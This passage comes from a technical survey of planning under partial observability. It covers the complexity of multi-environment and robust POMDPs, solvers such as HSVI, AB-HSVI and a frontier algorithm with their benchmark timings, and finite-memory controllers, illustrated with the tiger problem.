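This is about 0.1015 for H = 103 and 0.0964 for H = 104. A planner that finds the best policy for 104 steps and then acts arbitrarily therefore loses at most 0.1 compared with the best policy for the infinite horizon. Reducing the permitted error to 0.05 raises the number of steps only to 117. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.1 requires 688 steps. In the tiger problem, rewards range from −100 to 10, so the planner needs 195 steps for the same error at a discount factor of 0.95.

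This calculation is consistent with the undecidability result. If the optimal value differs from the threshold λ, a close enough approximation will eventually show which is larger. If they are equal, every approximation leaves a margin of error that includes λ, and the algorithm can't determine whether more precision would settle the comparison. Exact equality is the case that matters in the domino puzzle.

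Without discounting, distant rewards can matter as much as early ones, so cutting off the horizon gives no such guarantee. In Madani, Hanks and Condon's journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), the undecidability result for approximation covers only undiscounted objectives. Chatterjee and Chmelík note in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013) that it can be undecidable even whether the best probability of success is close to 1 or close to 0.

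### Several models without a prior

A planner with a prior over n models faces a single POMDP with n times as many states, so its problem is still in PSPACE. Without a prior, the problem looks harder. The best policy may be randomized, and the depth-first method above no longer works because it picks the best action at each history separately. In the tiger example with uneven hearing, the best action after hearing "left" depended on the reward the plan earned after hearing "right".

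Brice and colleagues prove that planning for a multi-environment POMDP with a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. The problem is at least as hard as planning for a POMDP, which is the special case with one model. Their new algorithm uses only polynomial memory and relies on the earlier result that a mixture of n deterministic policies is enough for n models.

Brice and colleagues guess the n policies one action at a time, which avoids storing them. The simpler method of guessing all the policies, writing them down and then checking them would need a lot of memory, because a deterministic policy for 20 steps with two observations has more than a million entries, and each further step doubles that number.

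1. At each history, the algorithm keeps one belief for each model. If the observations have ruled a model out, it marks that model as eliminated.
2. It guesses an action. For each observation that might follow, it updates the beliefs and continues from the longer history in the same way, until it reaches the horizon.
3. Once it has finished with everything that can follow a history, it has n numbers for that history, the expected reward from there on in each model. It passes these numbers back to the shorter history and erases the guesses that led to them.
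4. At the start of the tree, the algorithm is left with one list of n numbers for the whole policy. It repeats the process until it has n such lists.
5. It then solves a small linear program to check whether some mixture of the n lists has every entry at or above λ.

In the uneven-hearing example, the planner listens once and opens a door. Suppose the algorithm guesses "listen" and, after the sound "left", guesses "open the right door". The chance of avoiding the tiger is 1 if the tiger is on the left and 0 if it is on the right, so the algorithm records (1, 0) and erases the guess. After the sound "right", it guesses "open the left door" and records (0, 1). It then combines the two pairs using each model's probabilities for the sounds.

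- If the tiger is on the left, the result is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85.
- If the tiger is on the right, the result is 0.40 × 0 + 0.60 × 1 = 0.60.

The algorithm keeps only (0.85, 0.60). For the second policy, it might guess the left door after either sound, which gives (0, 1). The linear program finds the earlier weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the answer is yes for λ = 0.68. No sequence of guesses gives a yes for λ = 0.70.

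The numbers must also fit in memory. In this example, every probability is a multiple of 1/20. If the rewards are whole numbers, every expected reward over k steps is a whole number divided by 20^k, so each extra step adds only a few digits. Brice and colleagues prove a similar bound for any list of models.

A real computer can't make lucky guesses, but Walter Savitch proved in 1970 that an ordinary algorithm can replace a guessing one using at most the square of the memory the guessing one uses. Brice and colleagues also give an ordinary algorithm that uses less memory than this, but it is far too slow to use because it tries every list of numbers that a policy could conceivably earn.

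Cutting off a discounted problem after finitely many steps also works with several models. The 0.1 bound on later rewards holds in each model, so it holds in the worst case. But the proof assumes that nature chooses the model only once. If nature chooses again at every step, Brice and colleagues know of no exact complexity classification.

### Visible states with several models

Adding models can increase the complexity of planning much more when the states are visible. Planning for one MDP with a finite horizon is in P, but planning for a list of MDPs is PSPACE-complete.

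Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023) show why in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, using the same kind of formula. They give each clause its own model instead of hiding the clause in the state. The planner sees the value of every variable, and in each model it reaches the target if the values make that model's clause true. The earlier formula gives two models, and a planner that sets y to the opposite of x reaches the target in both. Any other rule for choosing y fails in one of them for some value of x. The planner now doesn't know which model is true, and this makes the problem as hard as a POMDP.

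Computing a policy can be hard even with only two possible models. Raskin and Sankur give polynomial-time algorithms for deciding whether one policy can reach a target with probability 1 in both of two MDPs. If the required probability is lower, such as 0.7, the problem is NP-hard, even when no run can return to an earlier state before it ends.

### Which problems stay in the same class?

Bovy and colleagues (2026) asked which restricted kinds of POMDP become harder when the planner has a list of models and a finite horizon.

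| What the planner sees | One model | Several models |
|---|---|---|
| Every state | P | PSPACE-complete |
| Nothing (a *blind* problem) | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Anything, but transitions and observations involve no chance | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Each state with its own probability, and otherwise nothing | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete, even if the models differ only in these probabilities |
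| Every state with the same nonzero probability, and otherwise nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete if the models differ only in this probability |
| No restriction | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The blind and chance-free problems stay in NP because of a property called *closure under hidden mixtures*. Suppose one of several blind models is chosen at random and the planner isn't told which. The planner then faces a larger POMDP whose hidden state includes the model. The planner still observes nothing, so this problem is also blind, and its best policy is a fixed sequence of actions.

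This holds for every prior. By the minimax theorem, the best guarantee equals the most the planner could earn under the least favourable prior, so the planner needs to mix only fixed sequences, and n of them are enough. A proof that some policy reaches λ therefore consists of n sequences of H actions, or 100 presses for a lock with five possible codes of 20 presses each. An algorithm can compute each sequence's value in each model and then solve a linear program for the weights.

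When transitions and observations are deterministic, the planner is uncertain only about the starting state and the model. Under a deterministic policy, each pair of starting state and model leads to exactly one run. With n models, a policy therefore has to specify actions along at most n · |S| runs of H steps each, and this list of actions is again a short proof. Drawing the model at random leaves the transitions and observations deterministic, so the larger problem is of the same kind.

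MDPs are not closed under uncertainty about the model. If one of several MDPs is drawn at random, and the planner sees the state but not which MDP was drawn, the combined problem is no longer an MDP.

Bovy and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard even when the MDPs have the same transitions, rewards and starting distribution, and differ only in the names that the planner sees for the states. The earlier construction hid a random clause from the planner. In the new one, the planner sees a colour for the clause, but red means the first clause and blue the second in one model, and the colours are swapped in the other.

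The planner can tell red from blue perfectly, but when it sees red it doesn't know which clause it has to satisfy. To avoid a loss in either model, its choices after red must satisfy both clauses. For m clauses, m models and m colours are enough, because each clause appears as red in one of the models. A robot would face the same difficulty if it had an accurate map of a building and could read every door number, but had several possible lists of which number belongs to which room.

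The proof with names relies on a state producing observations in one model that it can't produce in another. Bovy and colleagues also consider lists of models in which each state can produce the same observations in every model and only the probabilities differ. Their proof again gives each clause its own model, and after every variable it adds a guessing game in which the planner reaches its goal only by naming the side a coin landed on. The planner sees the coin with high probability if the latest value has made the model's clause true, and with low probability if it hasn't. Only a planner that satisfies every clause is likely to see the coin in every model.

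The problem is easier if the planner sees every state with the same probability and the models differ only in that probability. Seeing the state more often can't lower the best value, so the worst model is the one with the lowest probability of seeing the state. The planner only needs to solve the problem for that model.

### Reaching a target with no time limit

Some tasks only require the planner to reach a target eventually. The horizon is then infinite and there is no discounting, so the differences between one POMDP and a list of MDPs are much larger.

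| Question | One POMDP | A list of MDPs |
|---|---|---|
| Can a policy reach the target with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Can policies bring the probability as close to 1 as we like? | Undecidable | PSPACE-complete |
| Can a policy reach the target with at least a given probability, up to a small error? | Undecidable | Decidable |

EXPTIME is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in exponential time. It contains PSPACE, and its complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

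*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for "as close to 1 as we like" and for the approximate question. It illustrates the difference between the first two questions with a deck of cards. Suppose one of the 52 cards is missing. The planner may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as it likes, and then names the missing card. With probability 1 it will eventually see all 51 remaining cards, so if it waits until then, it names the right one. On average this takes about 230 looks.

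Now suppose the deck has an extra copy of one card instead. The planner can look many times and name the card it has seen most often. More looks bring its probability of success closer to 1, but never to 1, because a wrong card could still come up most often by luck. In both games, the planner sees everything except which of the 52 possible decks it has.

A list of MDPs is easier to solve than a POMDP because the unknown model doesn't change. Once an observation rules out a model, it stays ruled out, so a set of n models can shrink at most n − 1 times. Van der Vegt and colleagues use this in an algorithm that searches the possible sets depth first and solves a polynomial-size problem for each one. In a POMDP, the state can change, so a state that was ruled out can become possible again.

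The approximate question is decidable, but Chatterjee and colleagues' algorithm for it may need double exponential memory, so it is still far from practical. Deciding whether the probability can come arbitrarily close to 1 takes only polynomial time if the number of models is fixed.

Deciding whether a good policy exists can sometimes take far less memory than writing the policy down. Van der Vegt and colleagues construct a family of problems with 2n models and about 4n visible states in which any policy that reaches the target with probability 1 in every model needs at least 2^n memory states.

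1. The models form n pairs. In round i, the environment shows the planner either A or B. In one model of pair i, it always shows A. In the other model of the pair, it always shows B. In all the other models, it shows each with probability 1/2.
2. Each round therefore rules out exactly one model of a pair. After n rounds, n models are left, and there are 2^n possible sets of survivors.
3. The planner then has n guesses at the true model. A correct guess reaches the target, and a planner that has used up its guesses without success has failed.

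The planner has to guess exactly the n survivors, so it must remember the whole set. For n = 20, the problem has 40 models and about 80 states, but the policy needs over a million memory states. A 20-bit memory, one bit for each round, can represent all of these states, and the rule "guess the survivor of each pair" is a short program. The lower bound rules out a small finite-state controller, which has to list every memory state separately, but not a small program.

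In some problems, no policy with finite memory is optimal. In an example from Raskin and Sankur, the planner repeats an action whose results have slightly different probabilities in two models, until a random event ends the trial. It must then bet on one of the models, and the best choice is the one under which the sequence of results is more likely. This requires the planner to keep a running count that can grow without limit. A policy with finite memory cannot distinguish some counts that require different bets, so it does slightly worse.

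When policies can bring the success probability as close to 1 as we like in both models, finite memory is enough for any target below 1. The number of memory states needed to fail with probability at most ε grows no faster than (1/η²) · log(1/ε), where η is the smallest difference between the models' probabilities. Making η ten times smaller multiplies this bound by 100, while lowering ε increases it only logarithmically.

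### Is a typical problem this hard?

PSPACE-hardness concerns the hardest inputs, so a particular problem may be much easier. Over 104 steps of the tiger problem, a table with one action for every sequence of sounds would have 2¹⁰⁴, or about 2 × 10³¹, entries. But all that matters about the sounds is how many more came from one side than the other. This difference can take at most 207 values, so we can solve the Bellman equation almost instantly. The formulas in the hardness proof don't allow this reduction because many histories matter in different ways.

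The proofs also depend on very small differences in value. With 25 coin tosses and 200 clauses, a false formula may lower the best value by only 1/(200 × 2²⁵), or about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Bovy and colleagues prove that planning stays PSPACE-hard even if the planner sees the true state with probability 1/2 at every step. Their proof relies on runs in which the planner never sees the state, which happens in about one in a thousand trillion runs of 50 steps. A planner that ignored those runs would lose almost no value, but it could give the wrong answer to the exact question.

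Even approximating an optimal policy can be hard. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several kinds of POMDP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant amount, or a constant factor, of the best one unless complexity classes such as P and PSPACE are equal. The designer of a general planner for these problems must therefore choose between speed and a guarantee. A planner for one application might offer both if its problems have some structure that the hard examples lack.

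Two problems in the same class can also take very different amounts of time to solve. Multi-environment POMDPs and POMDPs are both PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can translate either into the other in polynomial time. But the translation may make the input much larger, and PSPACE-completeness doesn't limit how much slower a planner becomes when we add a second model.

An MDP can be hard to solve even though the problem is in P. The time is polynomial in the number of states, and describing an environment by its features can produce a great many states. An office robot with 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether mail is waiting or coffee is made, has 2³⁰ states, more than a billion. A POMDP with the same features has the same states, and its planner must also keep a probability for each of them.

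## How do planners with guaranteed error work, and how large a problem can they solve?

Planners can bound how far their answer is from the best one without listing every policy. Some discard partial plans that can't belong to an optimal policy. Others improve a lower and an upper bound on the optimal value until the two nearly meet. Depending on the method, the number of observations, the number of models or the horizon can limit how large a problem they can solve.

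### Building plans backwards

The exact method starts from the last step. With one step left in the tiger problem, each action gives one alpha-vector, which lists the reward if the tiger is on the left, then the reward if it is on the right. The vectors are (−1, −1) for listening, (−100, 10) for opening the left door and (10, −100) for opening the right door.

To make a plan one step longer, choose a first action a and, for each observation z, a vector α_z from the current list to continue with. Bovy and colleagues (2025) give the rule for the new vector, which is known as a *backup*:

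α(s) = R(s, a) + γ · the sum over s′ and z of T(s′ | s, a) · O(z | s′, a) · α_z(s′)

Suppose the planner listens, then opens the right door after "left" and listens again after "right". Without discounting, the new vector is

- −1 + 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−1) = 7.35 if the tiger is on the left,
- −1 + 0.15 × (−100) + 0.85 × (−1) = −16.85 if the tiger is on the right.

A list of m vectors leads to |A| · m^|Z| new ones, so without *pruning* the method would produce one vector for every deterministic policy. The planner can prune, or delete, a vector if another in the list is at least as high in every state, because any longer plan that continues with the deleted vector does at least as well with the other. For example, listening and then opening the door that the sound came from gives (−84.5, −84.5), and listening twice gives (−2, −2), so the planner deletes the first.

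| Steps | Vectors without pruning | Vectors built from the pruned list | Vectors left after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 27 | 27 | 5 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 75 | 9 |

At four steps, the planner builds 3 × 9² = 243 vectors instead of more than 14 million.

A stronger test reduces the nine vectors for three steps to seven. It removes (6.35, −17.85), which lies exactly halfway between two others, (7.7525, −30.4725) and (4.9475, −5.2275), so at every belief at least one of those two is as good. It also removes the mirror image of that vector. This test usually requires a small linear program for each vector, whereas comparing two vectors entry by entry takes little computation.

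The number of observations is the main obstacle for exact backups because it is the exponent in |A| · m^|Z|. A robot navigation problem in the experiments below has 4 actions and 28 observations. Its four one-step vectors would produce 4 × 4²⁸, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, two-step vectors, which the planner would have to build before pruning them.

### Backing up one belief at a time

*Point-based* methods avoid this by working on a limited set of beliefs. At each belief, the planner computes the next belief for each action and observation and picks the vector that is best there, instead of trying every combination of continuations. It then keeps only the best action's result. In the tiger problem at a belief of 0.85 with two steps left, listening leads to a belief of 0.97 after hearing "left", where opening the right door is best, and to 0.5 after hearing "right", where listening is best. The result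 is the vector (7.35, −16.85) from the example. The work grows with |A| · |Z| · m, so the number of observations is a factor instead of an exponent.

The new vector gives the value of an actual plan at every belief, so one backup can also raise the lower bound at beliefs the planner hasn't visited. During the run, the planner may still reach beliefs for which it prepared no vector. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) therefore adds a one-step lookahead to the policy of SARSOP, a point-based solver, and uses the result as a near-optimal baseline for judging learned policies.

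### From a list of vectors to a worst-case policy

An alpha-vector doesn't depend on the starting belief, so the same list is useful to a planner that has several models and no prior. Bovy and colleagues put the model's index into the hidden state, as described earlier, so that nature chooses one starting state per model. They then finish by solving two linear programs.

- *Nature's program* chooses a starting belief b and a number v, and makes v as small as possible. For every vector α in the list, the sum over s of b(s) · α(s) must be at most v.
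- *The planner's program* chooses a weight y(α) for each vector and a number v, and makes v as large as possible. For every starting state s, the sum over α of y(α) · α(s) must be at least v.

The entries of b can't be negative and must add up to 1, and the same is true of y. Nature's program finds the belief at which the value function is lowest, and the planner's program finds the mixture with the best worst case. Each program is the *dual* of the other, so by a standard theorem about linear programs, their best values of v are equal.

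In the tiger example with uneven hearing, the four deterministic policies have the vectors (0.85, 0.60), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.15, 0.40). Nature's program returns the least favourable prior found earlier, which puts probability 0.32 on the tiger being on the left. The planner's program returns the weights 0.8 and 0.2 on the first two vectors. Both programs give v = 0.68.

The programs usually take little computation to solve. The planner's program has one weight for each vector and one constraint for each model, so most of the computation goes into producing the list of vectors.

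To recover a policy from the vectors, the planner stores with each one the first action of its plan and, for each observation, a pointer to the vector for the rest of the plan. With (7.35, −16.85), it stores "listen", a pointer to (10, −100) for the sound "left", and a pointer to (−1, −1) for "right". At the start, the planner draws one vector using the weights y, takes its action, and then follows the pointers as observations arrive. If pruning has deleted the vector a pointer leads to, the planner uses one that dominates it.

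The method also works with an incomplete list of vectors. Bovy and colleagues prove that each vector's policy earns at least the value the vector gives for every starting state, even when the vectors are only underestimates. The planner's program therefore still returns a policy and a worst-case value that the policy is guaranteed to reach. With an incomplete list, the planner also needs an upper bound to know how much better another policy might be.

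### Searching between two bounds

*Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2012; first appeared in 2004) presents HSVI, an algorithm that keeps both a lower and an upper bound on the value function. It stores the lower bound as a list of alpha-vectors and the upper bound as a set of points, each a belief paired with a value. Because the value function is convex, it can't rise above the straight line between two of those points.

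The first bounds can be crude. Take the tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.95. Listening forever is worth −20, which is a lower bound. A planner that could see the tiger would open the safe door at every step and earn 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200, which is an upper bound. The true value is about 19.4. HSVI starts from the policies that always take the same action and from a somewhat tighter overestimate called the fast informed bound. It then repeats a depth-first search:

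1. Start at the initial belief.
2. Take the action with the highest upper bound. If the action is worse than that bound suggests, the visit will lower the bound, and a later search will try another action.
3. Among the observations that could follow, choose the one whose next belief contributes most to the remaining uncertainty, which depends on the gap between the two bounds there.
4. Continue until the gap at depth t is at most ε/γᵗ, where ε is the error that the user permits at the start.
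5. Go back along the path and update both bounds at each belief on it.

The planner stops when the gap at the initial belief is at most ε. The tolerance in step 4 grows with depth because later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.95, the search accepts a gap about ten times larger at depth 45 than at the start. HSVI searches only forward from the initial belief, so it skips beliefs that can't be reached from there. Smith and Simmons reported speedups of more than 100-fold over other solvers on some benchmarks, and applied HSVI to a rover problem ten times larger than most in the literature at the time.

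The method depends on discounting. Suppose the goal is to maximize the probability of reaching a target, without discounting. If an action only leads around a loop of beliefs, an upper bound of 1 at every belief in the loop is consistent with the Bellman equation, because each belief takes its value from the next. Local updates may then never lower the bound. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) addresses this by periodically recomputing the upper bounds for the explored beliefs together and gradually increasing the search depth.

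### Searching from the worst belief

HSVI closes the gap between its upper and lower bounds only at the belief it starts from. With several models and no prior over them, that starting belief isn't specified. AB-HSVI, an extension by Bovy and colleagues, solves nature's program between searches and starts each new search from the current worst-case belief.

In the uneven-hearing example, the first list contains only "always left" and "always right", with the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0). Nature's program puts the tiger on the left with probability 0.5, and the planner can guarantee 0.5. A search from that belief finds the opposite-door policy, which is worth 0.725 there. Adding its vector to the list moves the worst belief to 0.32 and raises the guarantee to 0.68. A search from 0.32 finds nothing better, so the upper bound there falls to 0.68 and the algorithm stops.

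The stopping rule is sound for any list of models, because a policy's worst-case value never exceeds its value under any prior over the models, including the current worst belief. An upper bound on the value achievable under that belief is therefore also an upper bound on the best possible guarantee. If the planner's current guarantee is within ε of this bound, it is within ε of the best possible.

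Bovy and colleagues tested AB-HSVI with a discount factor of 0.95 and a time limit of 3,600 seconds. The first benchmark was RockSample, the rock-collecting robot problem from earlier, where the models differ in which rocks are good. A good rock earns 10 and a bad one loses 10. The table shows results for a 3 × 3 grid with randomly placed rocks.

| Good rocks | Models | Solving every model separately | Finding one worst-case policy | Ratio |
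|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 2 | 20 s | 42 s | 2.1 |
| 2 of 3 | 3 | 164 s | 891 s | 5.5 |
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 44 s | 775 s | 18 |
| 1 of 4 | 4 | 44 s | 2,841 s | 65 |

With five rocks, one of them good, the search didn't finish. It still found a policy that guaranteed a value of 10.94 and proved that no policy could guarantee more than about 5.2 above that. An unfinished run is therefore useful, although the error here could be almost half of the guaranteed value.

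The number of models affects the running time most, and Bovy and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their method. Each extra model probably adds so much time because it adds a dimension to the set of starting beliefs, so the worst belief can change more between searches. In return for the extra time, the planner gets the protection mentioned earlier. With four rocks, the worst-case policy guarantees 14.4. The best policy for a known model earns between 17.2 and 18.1 but can lose 1.35 if a different model is true.

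Planning time also grows with the size of the grid and the distance to the rocks. With two rocks next to the starting square, it rose from 12 seconds for 9 states to 1,281 seconds for 99 states. On a 4 × 4 grid, moving the two rocks from nearby squares to the far corners raised it from 131 to 1,589 seconds without changing the number of states. The robot has to walk further before it earns any reward, so the search must go deeper.

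The second benchmark extends the endangered bird example. The states are levels of the bird population, and the conservationists can only see whether the population looks high or low. The experts disagree about which measures work best, how reliable the sightings are, or both. These problems are tiny, but they proved harder. When the experts disagreed about both, AB-HSVI needed 2,039 seconds to solve the problem with three population levels, three measures and three experts, and it solved none of the six larger problems within the limit. It solved five of seven problems when the experts disagreed only about the sightings, and two of seven when they disagreed only about the effects of the measures.

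Bovy and colleagues filled in these models at random and kept the difficult ones. Of 100 random problems with three levels, three measures and three experts who disagreed only about effects, 65 took less than 30 seconds. The results therefore show how hard a small problem can be rather than the typical difficulty. RockSample was probably easier because the robot can end the run by leaving the grid, whereas the conservationists' task never ends.

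### Keeping one payoff per model

Brice and colleagues start from histories instead of beliefs. As in their polynomial-memory algorithm, they summarise a plan for the remaining steps by its expected reward in each model. This takes one number per model, whereas an alpha-vector needs one for every state in every model.

Their algorithm builds a *frontier* for each history. The frontier lists every such payoff that a deterministic plan can reach, except those that another plan matches or beats in every model.

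1. If no steps are left, the frontier contains only the reward for the current state, averaged over each model's belief.
2. Otherwise, for each action, the algorithm updates the beliefs for every observation that could follow and builds the frontier of each longer history.
3. It forms every combination of one payoff per observation, and weights the payoffs in each model by that model's probabilities for the observations.
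4. It deletes the dominated results.

In the uneven-hearing example, the payoffs (1, 0) and (0, 1) after each sound combine into the four vectors already listed. The algorithm deletes (0.15, 0.40) because (0.85, 0.60) is higher in both models. A linear program over the other three vectors then finds the mixture.

Unlike the polynomial-memory algorithm, this one can use exponential memory in the worst case, but it is fast enough to run. Pruning is essential at longer horizons. On one RockSample problem, pruning reduced the time for six steps from 59 to 17 seconds. At seven steps, the algorithm took 154 seconds with pruning and ran out of its 16 GB of memory without it.

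### Which of the two is faster?

Brice and colleagues compared their algorithm with AB-HSVI on three benchmarks, again with a limit of 3,600 seconds. The benchmarks were RockSample, a problem in which a robot must find its goal in an office building and announce that it has arrived, and a problem in which a defender must decide whether an approaching aircraft is a friend or a foe. They required AB-HSVI to find the exact answer. The state counts in the table include only the states that the planner can reach within the horizon.

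| Problem | Models | States | Horizon | Frontier algorithm | AB-HSVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 3 × 3 grid | 2 | 26 | 4 | 0.23 s | 1.7 s |
| Robot navigation | 2 | 48 | 2 | 0.02 s | 304 s |
| Robot navigation | 2 | 48 | 6 | 914 s | Over 3,600 s |
| Aircraft | 3 | 15 | 6 | 271 s | Over 3,600 s |
| RockSample with seven rocks | 35 | 574 | 5 | 784 s | Over 3,600 s |
| RockSample, 5 × 5 grid | 2 | 30 | 7 | 164 s | 25 s |

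The frontier algorithm was faster on nearly every problem, often by a factor of thousands. It also handled large numbers of models much better. With seven rocks and a horizon of five, increasing the number of models from 21 to 35 raised its running time from 460 to 784 seconds.

The planner's running time grows steeply with the horizon. On the smallest RockSample problem, the time rose from 0.23 seconds at four steps to 2.1, 18 and 162 seconds at five, six and seven, increasing about ninefold with each added step. On the navigation problem, each added step multiplied the time by about 14. Seven steps was the longest horizon the planner solved within the time limit. If the ninefold growth continued, ten steps on the RockSample problem would take about 33 hours.

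On the 5 × 5 grid, AB-HSVI's time rose by about 3 to 5 seconds with each step added to the horizon, from 2.7 seconds at one step to 25 at seven, and by then it was the faster of the two. The same happened on a 6 × 6 grid. But on many other problems, it didn't finish even at short horizons.

The two programs were built for different tasks, so the comparison is less clear than it looks in the table. Bovy and colleagues designed AB-HSVI for infinite horizons with discounting and a permitted error. Brice and colleagues ran it on short horizons and allowed no error, so its two bounds had to meet exactly. They report that permitting an error barely changed its running time, but their detailed results include clear exceptions.

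On one aircraft problem with six steps, where rewards range from −100 to 20, AB-HSVI finished in 909 seconds with a permitted error of about 0.006, while the frontier algorithm didn't finish within an hour. On another, AB-HSVI took 323 seconds with a permitted error of 0.07, and the frontier algorithm took 1,099. On a navigation problem with two steps, where a correct announcement earns 1, permitting an error of 0.01 cut AB-HSVI's time from over an hour to 298 seconds, but the frontier algorithm took only 0.04 seconds. The frontier algorithm is therefore the better choice for exact answers over a few steps. With a small permitted error and more steps, neither program is the obvious choice.

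Brice and colleagues suggest that their algorithm could also handle discounted problems by cutting off the horizon. But at a discount factor of 0.95, the earlier example needed 104 steps for an error of 0.1, far more than seven. Seven steps would be enough for that error only at a discount factor of about 0.6 or less.

### When the probabilities can take any value in a range

Neither program handles a robust POMDP in which nature may choose any probabilities from a continuous set and may choose again at every step (dynamic uncertainty). *Robust partially observable Markov decision process* (Osogami, 2015) extends value iteration to this case, assuming that the uncertainty set is convex and (s, a)-rectangular.

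The backup then contains a minimisation. Suppose listening in the tiger problem is right with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and nature chooses separately for each position of the tiger. The planner listens, opens the right door after "left" and listens again after "right". Nature does the most damage by choosing 0.65 for both positions, so the vector is

- −1 + 0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × (−1) = 5.15 if the tiger is on the left,
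- −1 + 0.35 × (−100) + 0.65 × (−1) = −36.65 if the tiger is on the right.

With a known accuracy of 0.85, the same plan had the vector (7.35, −16.85).

Alpha-vectors still work here because the value function is still convex. This needs a proof, since the value function is convex for fixed probabilities, but nature takes a minimum over the probabilities, and a minimum of convex functions needn't be convex. Osogami's proof goes as follows.

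1. Treat the choice of continuations as a game in which the planner picks a vector for each observation and nature picks the probabilities.
2. Because nature's sets are convex, a minimax theorem lets the planner pick first without lowering the value, provided that the planner may also pick weighted averages of vectors. A weighted average corresponds to a random choice between continuations.
3. Once the planner has picked, nature can minimise for each hidden state separately, so its best choice doesn't depend on the belief.
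4. Each choice by the planner therefore gives one fixed vector, and the value function is the maximum of all of them, which is convex.

There are infinitely many weighted averages, so the exact list is usually infinite. A finite part of the list gives a lower bound on the true value. With a discount factor below 1, repeated backups converge, and a finite list can come as close to that value as we like.

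For practical use, Osogami combines the backup with HSVI. The planner can easily get an upper bound by fixing any allowed probabilities and computing an upper bound for the resulting ordinary problem. This bound holds because letting nature choose the probabilities can only lower the value. For the initial lower bound, the algorithm computes what each fixed action earns from each known state under the worst probabilities, then interpolates between the states.

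Backing up one belief requires solving an optimisation problem for each action. If linear inequalities describe nature's sets, each problem is a linear program with a variable for every combination of state, next state and observation, so 100 states and 28 observations give up to 280,000 variables. The amount of computation depends mainly on the size of this program multiplied by the number of beliefs that the planner backs up.

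The planner also has to solve such a program while it acts. Bayes' rule alone isn't enough to update its belief, because the true probabilities are unknown. Osogami's planner uses the probabilities that would be worst for it at the current belief. If the true probabilities differ from these, its belief is no longer the true distribution over the hidden states.

This planner can be far too cautious if the unknown probabilities never change, as in the examples of the dented blade and the microphone that may be wired backwards.

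Osogami tested the method on Heaven and Hell, a small maze with a good exit and a bad one. The planner can walk to a sign that shows which is which, but in the original problem the sign is wrong with probability 0.1. In the robust version, the error rate can be higher by a constant factor. If it can be high enough, the detour to the sign isn't worth taking, and the planner should walk straight to one of the exits. The algorithm found a robust policy in 24 seconds, which is encouraging for a problem of this size, but one small maze gives little idea of how the running time would grow on larger problems.

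## How much of the history can a policy forget?

The exact planners in the previous section could plan only a few steps ahead on many problems, largely because the number of histories grows so fast. A planner can avoid this growth by fixing in advance how much its policy may remember. This limit makes the policy much worse in some problems but no worse in others.

### Windows and controllers

A *window* policy chooses each action using only the last k actions and observations. With k = 2, the tiger problem's three actions and two sounds give 36 possible windows at each step, however long the run lasts.

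A *finite-state controller* can be more selective. It has a fixed set of memory states and two rules that take the current memory state n and the latest observation z. The action rule δ(n, z) gives a probability for each action, and the update rule η(n, z) gives one for each next memory state. Bovy and colleagues (2026) study *time-dependent* controllers, whose rules may change from step to step.

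A controller with two memory states can carry out the best policy over three steps of the tiger problem by using them to store the first sound.

| Step | Memory state | Latest sound | Action | Next memory state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | Listen | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | Left | Listen | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | Right | Listen | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | Left | Open the right door | – |
| 3 | 2 | Right | Open the left door | – |
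| 3 | 1 or 2 | The other sound | Listen | – |

This controller earns the full 2.72, whereas a planner with one memory state could do no better than listen throughout, for −3.

With an infinite horizon and a discount factor of 0.95, the best policy listens until it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other. A controller needs four memory states to follow this policy. It uses one to ignore the meaningless sound after opening a door, and the other three to record whether the left side was ahead, level or behind before the latest sound.

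No window can reproduce this policy exactly, because if the sounds alternate for longer than the window, the planner can't tell whether the two sides are level or one is ahead. But two sounds in a row disagree with probability 0.255, so the best policy needs more than ten sounds only about once in a thousand times (0.255⁵). A window of a dozen steps would therefore do almost as well.

A window can also lose all the information the policy needs. Suppose someone tells a robot at the start which of five rooms to go to, and the walk takes longer than the window. By the time the robot reaches the doors, the instruction has dropped out of the window, so the robot can't tell which door to choose. A controller with five memory states could store the room for the whole walk.

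### Why the planner has to search for a controller

The belief recursion works because the belief depends only on the actions and observations that occurred, not on the policy. With a limited memory, the probability of each hidden state given the memory state also depends on the rest of the controller. Suppose the planner remembers only the latest sound, and that sound was "left". If it always listens, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85. If it opens a door at every step, the sound came just after a reset and the probability is 0.5.

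This rules out working backwards from the last step. To choose the best action for a memory state, the planner needs the probabilities of the hidden states given that memory state, and these depend on earlier choices it hasn't made yet.

Evaluating a finished controller is easy, however. The hidden state and the memory state together form a Markov chain, a process that moves at random without any further choices. If each state s produces one fixed observation z, the chain moves from (s, n) to (s′, n′) with probability

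η(n′ | n, z) · the sum over a of δ(a | n, z) · T(s′ | s, a)

With 100 hidden states and 4 memory states, finding the controller's value takes 400 linear equations.

Finding the best controller is the hard part. Over ten steps of the tiger problem, a deterministic controller with two memory states has 2 × 2 × 10 = 40 entries, one for each combination of memory state, sound and step. Each entry holds one of three actions and one of two next memory states, so there are up to 6⁴⁰, or about 10³¹, controllers. That is far fewer than the number of unrestricted policies, which has 489 digits, but still too many to list.

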